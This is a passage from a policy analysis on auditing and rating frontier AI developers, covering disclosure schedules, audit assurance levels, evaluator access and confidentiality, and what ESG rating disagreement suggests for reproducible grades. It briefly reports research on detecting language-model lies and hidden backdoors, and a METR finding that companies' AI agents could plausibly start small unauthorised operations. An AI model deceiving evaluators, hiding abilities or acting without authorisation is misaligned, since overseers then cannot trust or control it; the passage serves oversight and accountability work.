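Governance facts are easier to publish, since knowing who can stop a release doesn't help anyone steal a model. But a formal power may have little effect. Suppose A's safety committee can block a release unless the chief executive overrules it, while B's committee can only advise. If A's chief executive overruled all three of the committee's objections last year, and B's chief executive accepted all three from B's committee, then B's arrangement worked better in practice, even though A's committee has more formal power. The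 rater therefore needs a record of objections and their outcomes, as well as an organisation chart.

A rater also needs to know which rules applied to each decision. OpenAI has two overlapping documents on severe risks, the *Frontier Governance Framework* and the *Preparedness Framework*, and the first warns that the second may define catastrophic risk differently. A release could be acceptable under one definition and not the other.

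### Rows for the disclosure schedule

Every developer reports on the same 12 months and gets the same extra time afterward to find incidents from that period. As before, a developer that answers "not measured" or "withheld" must give a reason.

| Item | What counts | Format | Recipient | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | All use on each access route | Conversations, agent hours and monthly users | Public: ranges. Rater: figures | Auditor compares the figures with server and billing records |
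| Purpose of use | A random sample of use, sorted into fixed categories | Percentages by task, sector and country | Public | Auditor sorts part of the sample again |
| Incidents | Every event that meets the schedule's definition, whoever found it | Separate faults and people affected, by type and severity; dates of start, detection and end | Public: totals. Rater: case records | Auditor compares them with logs, complaints and public databases |
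| Near misses | Events that could have caused an incident but did not | Number, type and what prevented harm | Rater | Auditor looks for misfiled incidents in a sample |
| Detection | Monitors, user reports and staff reports | Share found by each; estimated miss rate, with a range | Public: miss rate. Rater: method and data | Auditor plants staged incidents and compares the lists |
| Deployers' reports | Customers who send the developer incident counts | Share of total use that they cover | Public | Auditor contacts a sample of customers |
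| Safeguard performance | Every filter and monitor in service | Dangerous requests missed, harmless requests blocked, time out of service and time to fix | Public: summary. Rater: full | Auditor runs a fixed set of requests |
| Enforcement | Warnings, bans, appeals and reversals | Numbers, with dates of any change in rules or detection | Public | Auditor reviews a sample of cases |
| Weight security | Access to full weights, outside tests, overdue repairs, intrusions and attempted thefts | Ranges, dates and a grade for each control | Public: ranges and test results. Rater: grades. Auditor: full | Outside team tries to copy a dummy file |
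| Internal use | Agents and unreleased models that staff use | Agent hours, permissions, share reviewed, actions stopped and pauses | Public: summary. Rater: full | Auditor compares the figures with access logs |
| Release decisions | Everyone who can stop, delay or overrule a release | Powers, rules applied, and each objection with its outcome | Public: powers and number of objections. Rater: full | Auditor reads minutes and interviews those involved |
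| Staff concerns | Safety reports through any internal channel, and complaints of retaliation | Number, time to resolve and outcome | Public: numbers. Rater: anonymised summaries | Auditor interviews staff in confidence |

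## Checking the disclosures and protecting confidential information

A rater can follow its method correctly and still publish a wrong grade if the developer's answers are wrong. Suppose a grade is the average of ten items, each scored from 0 to 100. If honest mistakes put each score off by about 10 points in a random direction, they partly cancel, and the average is typically off by 10 / √10, or about 3 points. If the developer instead overstates every answer by 10 points, the errors don't cancel, and the grade is 10 points too high. Adding more items would reduce the error from honest mistakes but not the error from overstatement.

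A rating can be wrong even if the developer hasn't lied. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. That doesn't mean the risk was high, but a rater that had copied Anthropic's conclusion would have relied on an inadequately supported claim. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of the review, the second covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

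### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion. To see how they differ, suppose B has trained a second model, B-2, that its staff use but B has left off its list of internal models.

At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system. The auditor tests several versions through a programming interface with the safety filters on and off, reads the model's written reasoning and interviews key staff. This can uncover dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between B's policies and its documents. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that B-1 can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. But the auditor takes B's statements largely on trust, so wouldn't find B-2, and could miss abilities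 that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal. The audit costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000.

An AAL-2 audit takes months and also covers the company's practices. The auditor sees samples of logs, computing records and records of release decisions. It also interviews staff in several departments and repeats some of the developer's tests. This can reveal carelessness, cherry-picked results and rules that staff ignore. The auditor might report that it reproduced B's tests and confirmed that B followed its release procedure for B-1. The audit would cost $1 million or more.

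AAL-2 still depends on sampling. If B misreported 5 of 100 test results and the auditor repeats 10 tests chosen at random, the auditor has a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five. Repeating 30 raises the chance to 84%. The auditor would probably miss B-2 unless the sampled computing records included its training.

At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years and may examine anything it likes, including the internals of every model. It also accounts for all the company's computing. If B's chips did more work than the listed models required, the auditor would ask what the extra work was, and B would have to explain B-2. The auditor would typically conclude that the computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. B could still deceive the auditor by tampering with the monitoring.

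AAL-4 assumes the developer is trying to cheat. It adds tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and several audit teams working independently of one another. The auditors could then confirm that B had kept to a computing limit, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Brundage and colleagues suggest this level for checking an agreement between the US and China. AAL-4 could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or chips altered before delivery.

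AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year, though all these estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditing one system at each of nine developers would cost $2.7 million to $5.4 million at AAL-1, and at least $9 million at AAL-2.

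Time may limit audits more than money does. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading companies, so an AAL-2 audit of one model could finish after the next is released. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose basing the timing of each check on how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and monitor settings such as filters automatically.

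### Which access supports which claim

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and some ability to retrain the model. White-box access gives the evaluator all the model's internal calculations.

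An auditor needs other kinds of access to check claims about the company. Brundage and colleagues list nearly 40 kinds in all, from model weights to casual conversations with employees. The table matches the main ones to claims that A or B might make.

| Access | A claim it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The assistant refuses requests for attack code | Abilities that the filters hide |
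| Version without safeguards | The model couldn't help an attacker who got past the filters | Abilities that need better elicitation or retraining |
| Retraining and token probabilities | A low score reflects low ability, not a trained habit of refusing | Some deliberately hidden behaviour |
| Model internals | The model isn't hiding an ability or giving answers it represents as false | Whatever the detection method wasn't built for |
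| Documents and minutes | The safety committee approved the release | Pressure or objections that nobody wrote down |
| Logs and computing records | The register of test runs is complete | Activity outside the logged systems |
| Interviews and observation | Staff follow the written procedure | What staff don't know or won't say |
| Complaints and outside reports | The incident list includes the cases that users reported | Harm that nobody noticed |

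A signed statement from management is also on the list. It checks nothing by itself, but it records who vouched for a claim.

More access doesn't always make an audit more accurate. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to do three audit tasks, varying each network's size, number of queries and access to the audited model's internals. The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. For this task, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered most, and access to the model's internals helped little. That makes sense, because unequal treatment shows up in the outputs. To check whether the bank's loan adviser treats men and women alike, an auditor mainly needs to submit many applications.

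In the second task, a dishonest developer passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditing networks by how often they ranked a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries they got. Networks given the model's raw score and its internal layers averaged about 0.7.

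The third task was to detect lies by large language models. The networks scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals. They scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to the internal layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that same access. All these scores were for kinds of lie the networks had trained on. On new kinds, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and the deepest access. An auditor who has seen a model's internals therefore can't guarantee that they have caught its lies.

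The first two experiments used very small models with five inputs, so their exact figures won't carry over to a frontier model, but the general finding that the most useful kind of access depends on the claim probably will. This finding also helps address a disagreement over whether one kind of access can replace another. Charnock and colleagues argue that it can't, since a hidden backdoor may be very hard to find from outputs even for an evaluator who has the full training data. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries or computing can sometimes make up for shallower access. A rater should therefore set the minimum access for each claim separately and require it of every developer.

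The minimum should include enough time for evaluation. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about one week. An evaluator with a week can run its existing tests but has little time to build new ones or repeat those that failed.

### Asking for information and being refused

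Goyal and colleagues note that the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research who examined the Hugging Face break-in had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Readers depend on OpenAI's own report for what happened before and after those dates.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator write a plan in advance that fixes its question and methods and lists the evidence it needs, how it will get access and for how long. The public body that licenses evaluators would then decide whether the request is proportionate to the question and the risk. Suppose an evaluator wants to check whether B left out bad results from its hacking tests of B-1. Requesting the transcript of every test may be excessive, but requesting the full list of runs is not.

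If B objects, it has to propose an alternative. It might offer the full list of runs and let the evaluator choose 50 transcripts at random to read in B's office. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a final and binding decision. In its report, the evaluator then states what it couldn't obtain and which conclusions this affects, and separates the planned tests from any it added later. The evaluator must also record the reason for each new request.

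This procedure would stop developers from quietly refusing access and evaluators from collecting secrets they don't need. Its main weakness is that most of the bodies involved don't exist yet or have no authority over AI evaluations. It also needs deadlines, because a developer that releases a model every two months could win a dispute by prolonging it until its next model is out.

### What has to stay secret

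Developers have good reasons to resist some requests besides those for model weights. Even token probabilities can be sensitive. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used them to work out the dimensions of a model's network. Records of how testers got past a safeguard would help an attacker do the same. An auditor who works for two developers could also unintentionally pass one's methods to the other.

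Privacy law also restricts access to customers' conversations, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material. The auditor has secrets of its own, such as private test questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that protect the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer.

There is no agreed standard for how much protection is enough. Kalkar and colleagues warn that developers will refuse access if protection is too weak, and can suppress unwelcome findings if it is too strong. They criticise Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" as vague. The arbitrator would need something more precise, such as a list of what an auditor may read, copy and publish.

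### Ways to protect it

The simplest protection is for auditors to read sensitive records on the developer's premises, using a monitored computer and an account that expires. This makes copying difficult, but it also shows the developer which files interest the auditor. An auditor who suspects that B has hidden a model could request a wide range of computing records to avoid revealing which one matters.

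Companies considering a merger often use a "clean team", a small group that sees confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. In an AI audit, two people could inspect B's filter settings and tell the rater only whether the settings match B's description. METR (2026) uses a similar principle internally. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR, and limits who knows what.

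A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. B could load its model into the enclave, the auditor could load its questions, and only the scores would come out. The software group OpenMined has tested this method with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

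Some confidential information has to be removed from the final report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is much better than no statement, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important. A stricter rule would be to mark every cut, give a reason such as "security" or "personal data", and state whether the missing passage favoured the developer.

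An evaluator can also write several reports. Kalkar and colleagues propose five tiers:

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The evaluated company and the licensing body; a regulator or court where action is needed | The full findings, including confidential details |
| Arbitrators and expert panels | The parts that bear on their dispute |
| Developers and deployers, including for purchasing or insurance | Findings about their own system, without the other company's secrets |
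| Lawmakers and organisations that set standards | Anonymous results combined from many evaluations |
| The public | A standard statement of what the evaluator examined, the result and its limits |

None of these tiers is designed for raters. The public statement has too little detail for grading, and the anonymous results don't name the developers. A rater would need its own tier, with the auditor's result for each row of the disclosure schedule and the confidential figures that support it.

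Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish the summary itself if the auditor attests that it is fair. They would also let the company correct factual errors in the draft, and would keep a record of its objections so readers could see how the auditor answered them.

### What evaluators have tried so far

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the broadest trial so far, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential facts it could publish, and then wrote a public report that the companies had no right to veto. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started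 small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them highly robust.

The trial shows that competing companies will give the same evaluator access to similar information in the same month. But any of them could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, and a company that expected a bad result had a strong incentive to do so. METR also allowed companies to remove or anonymise details, and noted the changes only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says it did not design the trial to provide robust accountability.

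The trial's level of assurance falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covered whole companies, as an AAL-2 audit would, but the assessment window was only one month. Evaluators have been slower to get deeper access. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a leading company's closed model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies.

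### Whether publication is enough

One could argue that ratings should use only public information, since anyone can check it, including critics to whom no developer would give confidential access. Users, for example, discovered that Cursor had built Composer 2 on a Chinese model. Confidential access can also make an evaluator cautious. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced its trial. METR was reluctant to object to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

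This is a serious objection to confidential audits that developers can end when they like, but a weaker argument for relying on publication, because outsiders can check only what leaves a trace outside the company. Cursor's users could examine its product, but B's customers would never come across B-2 or the nine test runs that B threw away before publishing the tenth. If a rating required everything to be public, developers would also have a good excuse to leave out their security details, which matter a great deal to the grade.

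Product safety rules offer a sensible compromise. Manufacturers of many goods sold in the EU may themselves declare that their products meet the rules, as long as they test the products, keep the records and accept legal responsibility. Brundage and colleagues explain that for high-risk products, an accredited outside body must also review the design and run tests. A disclosure schedule could likewise accept A's own statement of its assistant's context length, which any user can test, but require an audit of how A protects its weights.

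### Comparing developers checked at different levels

Not every developer will undergo the same checks. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A rater that relied on the institute's tests would have had no result for that model.

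Unequal checks can distort a comparison even when both developers pass. Suppose that 20% of developers' claims to have followed their release procedure are false, and that an AAL-1 audit catches 10% of the false claims and an AAL-2 audit catches 60%. If B passes an AAL-1 audit, the chance that its claim is false is still

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

If A passes an AAL-2 audit, the chance is

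(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%.

Both developers "passed", but A's result deserves more confidence. When auditors count faults, a thorough audit makes a developer look worse because it finds more of them, just as close monitoring finds more incidents.

Requiring the same audit level for every developer could be wasteful. A small developer whose models are far behind the frontier may not be able to afford a $1 million audit and may not pose enough risk to justify one. Brundage and colleagues accept that the level should depend on the risk. But if the rater lowered the requirement to AAL-1 for everyone, it would lose what the deeper audits found at the most dangerous companies.

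A better approach is to record the assurance level for each item and compare developers only on evidence that auditors checked to the same depth. In the example, the rater would compare A and B on what an AAL-1 audit covers and report A's AAL-2 findings separately. The assurance level should appear wherever the grade does, so that an insurer can give A credit for the deeper audit. The rater should not compare developers on claims about deliberate concealment, such as whether a developer has hidden a model like B-2, until auditors can reach AAL-3.

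The rater also needs permission to compare developers. Although METR had similar access to all four companies in its trial, it tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between them. A rater should get this permission from every developer before it sees any confidential information, because a company is much less likely to agree once it knows it will rank last.

### Rows for the disclosure schedule

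The auditor fills in these rows, since they describe the audit itself. Developers can add a comment but can't change an entry.

| Item | What counts | Format | Recipient | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance level | Every row of the schedule, including those that nobody checked | AAL or "unchecked", with the auditor's name and the date | Public | Oversight body inspects a sample of audits |
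| Access given | Model versions, depth of access, records, interviews and working days | List for each claim | Public: summary. Rater: full | Developer and auditor both sign the list |
| Requests refused or replaced | Every request that the developer did not meet in full | Request, reason, substitute offered and conclusions affected | Public, with hazardous details removed | Arbitrator reviews disputed entries |
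| Changes to the draft | Every correction or cut that the developer requested | Number, reason and whether the auditor agreed | Public: summary. Rater: full | Oversight body compares the drafts |

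## Turning disclosures into ratings that different raters can reproduce

Two raters can read the same answers from developers A and B and give different grades, even if an auditor has confirmed every answer. ESG ratings have had this problem for years. Investors use them to judge companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as emissions, treatment of staff and board independence. Thousands of companies now publish reports on these matters, but the raters who read them still disagree.

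### How far ESG raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters' scores for the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. If scores are normally distributed, two raters with a correlation of 0.54 will rank a random pair of companies in the same order about 68% of the time, and two with a correlation of 0.99 will do so about 95% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. A company in one ESG rater's top tenth could be below average on another's scale.

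To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and lobbying, and estimated the weight each rater gave each category. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence. For example, one rater might score labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Differences in scope accounted for 38%, because some raters cover categories that others leave out, and different weights accounted for only 6%. Under a second method, scope mattered as much as measurement, so the exact split is uncertain, but weights mattered little under both methods.

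Raters differed even on simple facts. Two raters' scores for whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board correlated at only 0.59. Raters who scored a company well in one category also tended to score it well in the others, possibly because an analyst who covers a whole company forms a general impression of it. This tendency explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. An organization rating AI developers could reduce it by having each analyst score one item for every developer, instead of every item for one developer.

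### Does more disclosure help?

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Research on credit ratings has found the opposite, as one would expect. For the ESG study, the researchers studied 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, using scores from three raters and a separate measure of how much each company disclosed. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores a company received in one year, which averaged 12.3 points on a 100-point scale. When a company's disclosure rose by one standard deviation, disagreement rose by 1.4 points, or about 11%.

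For example, the software company Workday's sustainability report grew from 54 pages to 98. Thomson Reuters then raised Workday's environmental score, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

Christensen and colleagues suggest that raters agree about companies that don't disclose because they fill the gaps with similar assumptions. If a company says nothing about an issue that matters in its industry, raters assume it performs badly. If hardly anyone in the industry discloses the issue, they assume the company is average. Once the company publishes an injury rate, raters may disagree about whether that rate is good or whether to use a different measure, such as working days lost. If this is right, some of the agreement about companies that don't disclose comes from raters making the same guesses, not from evidence of how those companies perform.

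Companies choose how much to disclose, so something else might explain the link. The researchers therefore looked at places that made ESG disclosure compulsory, and found that disagreement about companies there also rose relative to disagreement about companies elsewhere. They advise caution about this test because many of the affected companies came from a few countries.

Later studies are more favourable to disclosure. Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Voluntary ESG Reporting Resolve Disagreement among ESG Rating Agencies?*, found that rating agencies disagreed less about US companies that chose to issue ESG reports. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (2022), adds that the link was stronger when an outside firm had attested to the report. Agencies also disagreed less when reports were longer, but more when reports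 were more positive. In *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure*, the same team reviewed 51 papers and concluded that disclosure can reduce disagreement, depending on its form and setting.

The form of disclosure seems to matter a good deal to whether raters agree. *ESG Reporting Divergence*, by Cheng, Lou and Yang, found that raters disagreed more where companies' reports were less alike. *ESG Rating Disagreement and Sustainability Reporting*, by Arena, Azzone and colleagues (2025), found that outside assurance reduced disagreement about large European and US companies. Companies that pay for assurance may differ in other ways, but both studies, which used different samples, link the form of disclosure to how much raters disagree.

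The evidence on whether reporting standards make raters agree is mixed. Kimbrough and colleagues found more agreement about companies that followed a common standard at an advanced level, while Arena and colleagues found that adopting standards made no difference. A likely explanation is that a reporting standard specifies what companies should publish, but each rater still chooses what to measure and how to score it. An AI disclosure schedule would therefore also need a published scoring method.

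### From an answer to a score

Take the item on how quickly a developer fixes known ways around its safeguards. Suppose A fixed five last year, after 2, 3, 4, 5 and 86 days. One rater uses the median, 4 days, and another uses the mean, 20 days. If the pass mark is 14 days, A passes with the first rater and fails with the second, although both used the same audited figures. The definition has to specify the statistic, the period covered, and when counting starts and stops for each fix.

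The American Accounting Association's *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About*, a summary of the published version of Christensen's study, notes that outcomes leave more room for interpretation than inputs. Raters could agree almost perfectly if they looked only at an input, such as whether a developer has a policy on fixing flaws, but an insurer would learn very little from that. It is better to rate outcomes and define them carefully.

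The rater should set pass marks before it sees any answers, so that it can't choose them to suit a favoured developer. With a single pass mark of 14 days, 13 and 15 days get different results, while 15 and 150 days get the same one. Using several bands loses less information, but each added boundary is another place where two raters can differ.

Weights may matter more in AI ratings than the 6% for ESG suggests. ESG ratings combine dozens of categories, so changing a few weights probably moves the total only a little. Suppose an AI rating has two parts, safeguards against misuse and security. Developer A scores 90 and 40, and developer B scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, B leads by 67.5 to 65. If safeguards count for 60%, A leads by 70 to 66. The order changes when the weight on safeguards passes about 54%, and it would be hard to defend 50% as right and 55% as wrong. A rater should publish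 that threshold so that readers can see when a ranking depends on the choice of weights.

An average also lets A's good safeguards make up for its weak security. That makes little sense if a thief who copies A-1 can run it without the safeguards. A minimum requirement would prevent this, for example by capping the overall grade at C for any developer that scores below 50 on security.

With minimum requirements, a small scoring error can change whether a developer passes. Suppose the minimum is 50, a developer deserves a 52, and each rater's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each rater will then fail the developer about 34% of the time, and two raters will disagree about whether it passes about 45% of the time. Raters should reserve minimums for the few items where one failure undoes everything else, and have a second analyst score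 anything close to the minimum.

Each total also needs a margin of error that covers sampling in tests, estimated detection rates and unanswered items. If A scores 66 and B scores 63, each with a standard error of 3, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2. On those figures alone, there is roughly a one in four chance that B is actually better, so the rater shouldn't rank them.

### Testing whether raters agree

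Before publishing any grades, a rater can give the same files to two teams that score them separately. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far they agree. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, but it can cover any number of raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Berg and colleagues calculated an agreement score of 0.55 for the six ESG raters. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

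With nine developers, an alpha for the overall grades would be very imprecise. But if the schedule has 50 items, the two teams will produce 450 pairs of scores, enough to show which definitions need rewriting. Totals alone would hide some of the disagreement, because errors partly cancel when a rater adds up the items. The ESG raters' environmental scores correlated at 0.53 on average, but their scores for water, one part of the environmental total, correlated at only 0.36.

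High agreement doesn't make a method good, since two teams that apply the same bad rule will agree perfectly. Partly for this reason, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings themselves, arguing that it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. The argument is at least as strong for AI safety, where the methods are younger. Raters can keep different methods as long as each publishes its own in enough detail for another team to get the same grade from the same file. Readers can then trace any disagreement between two raters to particular items.

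### When answers are missing

The rule for missing answers can decide a ranking, as an earlier example showed, and it can also discourage a developer from answering. Suppose a rating has ten items of equal weight. Developer A answers all ten and passes six, while developer B answers five and passes four. The last column of the table shows the effect of B answering a sixth item and failing it.

| Rule for missing answers | A | B | Who ranks higher | B after admitting a failure |
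|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 60% | 80% | B | 67% |
| Count them as failures | 60% | 40% | A | 40% |
| Assume a 50% pass rate | 60% | 65% | B | 60% |
| Leave them open | 60% | 40% to 90% | Unknown | 40% to 80% |

B beats A if it would pass at least three of the five missing items. If each item has an independent 80% chance of passing, like the items B answered, B has a 94% chance of beating A. If each has only a 20% chance, because B is hiding what looks bad, B has a 6% chance. The disclosed evidence is identical in both cases. Berg and colleagues had to make such an assumption in their study, and scored missing data as zero.

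The last column matters as much as the ranking. If the rater ignores gaps or fills them with an average, B's score falls when it discloses a failure. Counting gaps as failures avoids this but gives B no reason to disclose, since its score stays at 40% either way. The rater could add a small penalty for "withheld", or at least print the number of withheld items beside the grade.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take a different approach. Their scale has four levels:

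1. The evaluator had inadequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, without evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and the state of the art.

A company that hides its records therefore can't rank above one that discloses bad records. Kim and colleagues tried their framework on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. This was a reasonable first test, but neither pilot involved a frontier developer or compared competitors.

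Level 1, the lowest, describes the evidence, while the other three levels describe the system, so a developer at level 1 may be safer than one at level 2. Averaging the numbers will hide that distinction, so the label "inadequate access" would be less misleading than a 1. The rater also has to decide how many gaps make access inadequate. If the limit is two, B gets no grade despite its four passes.

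Combining rules seems fairest. The rater would count each gap as a failure and publish the full range beside the grade, but would report inadequate access if the gaps exceeded a fixed number.

Missing items that don't apply to B shouldn't count against it. If two of its five missing items concern a chat product and B doesn't have one, the rater should score B on the remaining eight items, which gives a range of 50% to 88%.

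### One grade or several

Kim and colleagues give the whole system a single grade, which is convenient for a contract or an insurance policy. Random errors also affect an overall grade less than a grade for one risk, because the overall grade is based on more items.

A single grade would hide an important difference between A and B in the earlier example. Their totals, 65 and 67.5, are almost the same, but A's main weakness is theft and B's is misuse. An insurer covering stolen model weights should charge A more, while a school choosing a chatbot may reasonably prefer A. Both need a profile that grades each risk separately and gives a margin of error for each grade. A rater can still add an overall grade for readers who want one, if it prints the weights and minimums used to calculate it alongside.

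### Absolute and relative scales

An absolute scale compares a developer with a fixed requirement, and a relative scale compares it with its peers. Credit ratings are mostly absolute. Most ESG raters grade companies against others in the same industry, but they define industries differently. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, give the example of British American Tobacco. Refinitiv classed it under food and beverages, while MSCI and S&P classed it under tobacco. S&P's tobacco group had nine companies, and MSCI's had 36 peers.

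In a simulation where two raters measured nearly the same things, these differences accounted for about 30% of the disagreement at the industry level. Disagreement was also greater for private companies, perhaps because raters rely more on industry benchmarks when a company discloses little.

AI raters would face the same problem. If one rater compares B with nine frontier developers and another compares it with 40 AI companies of all sizes, B could rank seventh on both lists, which would put it in the bottom half of the first and the top fifth of the second.

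A worse fault of a relative scale, for safety purposes, is that nobody's grade would change if every developer's safeguards deteriorated equally. An absolute scale would show the decline, but its requirements must be meaningful, and AI has no equivalent of the default rates used to test credit ratings. The requirements also have to become stricter as models become more capable. A filter that misses 5% of dangerous requests may be tolerable on a model that knows little virology, but not on one that outperforms experts. Raters should therefore base grades on absolute requirements, revise those requirements on announced dates, and publish a developer's rank only as extra information.

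### What raters should disclose about themselves

Investors pay for ESG ratings, so companies can't shop for a generous ESG rater as they can for a credit rater. Conflicts of interest still arise through ownership. HKU Business School's *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* reports higher ratings for companies that shared an owner with the rater, though the study covered only one rating agency. *Peer Groups Matter* cites research finding that ESG raters bought by credit rating agencies tended to rate companies too highly if those companies were already paying the parent agency for credit ratings. An AI rater should therefore disclose who pays for its ratings, who owns it, and who its owners' other customers are.

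The EU now regulates ESG raters, and requires them to publish their methods, models and main assumptions. ESMA's *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025), from the EU's markets regulator, sets out the public disclosures in a table with a fixed order and structure. After consulting on a draft, ESMA removed some items because they added too little to justify the burden. A fixed table lets users put two raters side by side, and AI raters could adopt one without waiting for a law:

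| Item | What the rater publishes | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Definitions, pass marks, weights, minimums and the rule for gaps, with a version number | Recalculate a grade |
| Scale | Absolute or relative; the full peer group if relative | See whether a change came from the developer or its peers |
| Money and ownership | Owners, funders, paying customers, and the owners' other business with rated developers | Look for favouritism |
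| Agreement | Results of the two-team test for each item | Discount unreliable items |
| Past ratings | Every grade as first published, including withdrawn ones | Check the rater's record |
| Corrections | Old grade, new grade, cause, and who found the error | Tell a rater's mistake from a developer's |

Staff can have conflicts of interest too. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and the same rule would suit raters.

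Past ratings need care when the method changes. Christensen and colleagues mention that Thomson Reuters revised its ESG method and issued new ratings for earlier years. Restated ratings are useful for following a trend on one scale, but they can't show how good the original judgements were. Suppose a rater gave developer A a grade of B in January, A had a serious incident in March, and the rater then restated the January grade as a D under a new method. Anyone who saw only the restated ratings would think the rater had anticipated the incident.

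### When a rating should expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions their findings depend on, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. Ratings could work the same way. A's misuse grade might depend on the hash of A-1's weights, the filters in use and the list of tools. If A adds a tool that runs code, the misuse grade should lapse that day, while the grade for how A treats whistleblowers can remain.

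A grade lapses when the rater no longer knows whether it is right, whereas a downgrade means the rater has evidence of something worse. On the day A adds the tool, the rater should show "under review", with the old grade and its date, and downgrade A only if new tests show more misuse. The rater can downgrade at once when the facts are already clear, for example after a theft of weights. If an auditor discovers in June that B's January figures were wrong, the rater should correct the January grade, because B's safeguards didn't get worse in June.

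A developer could exploit the "under review" status by changing its product whenever a bad grade seemed likely. The status therefore needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which the rater treats any unanswered item as withheld.

A rater could not review every change in full, since nine developers each changing something every week would require 468 reviews a year. It could instead send each developer's system 200 new dangerous requests a week and open a review when the system's filter misses 18 or more. If a filter normally misses 5% of requests, or 10 out of 200, chance alone would trigger a review after about 1.2% of tests, or roughly six times a year across the nine developers. If a filter's true miss rate doubled to 10%, the rater would have about a 70% chance of detecting the change in one week and about a 90% chance within two.

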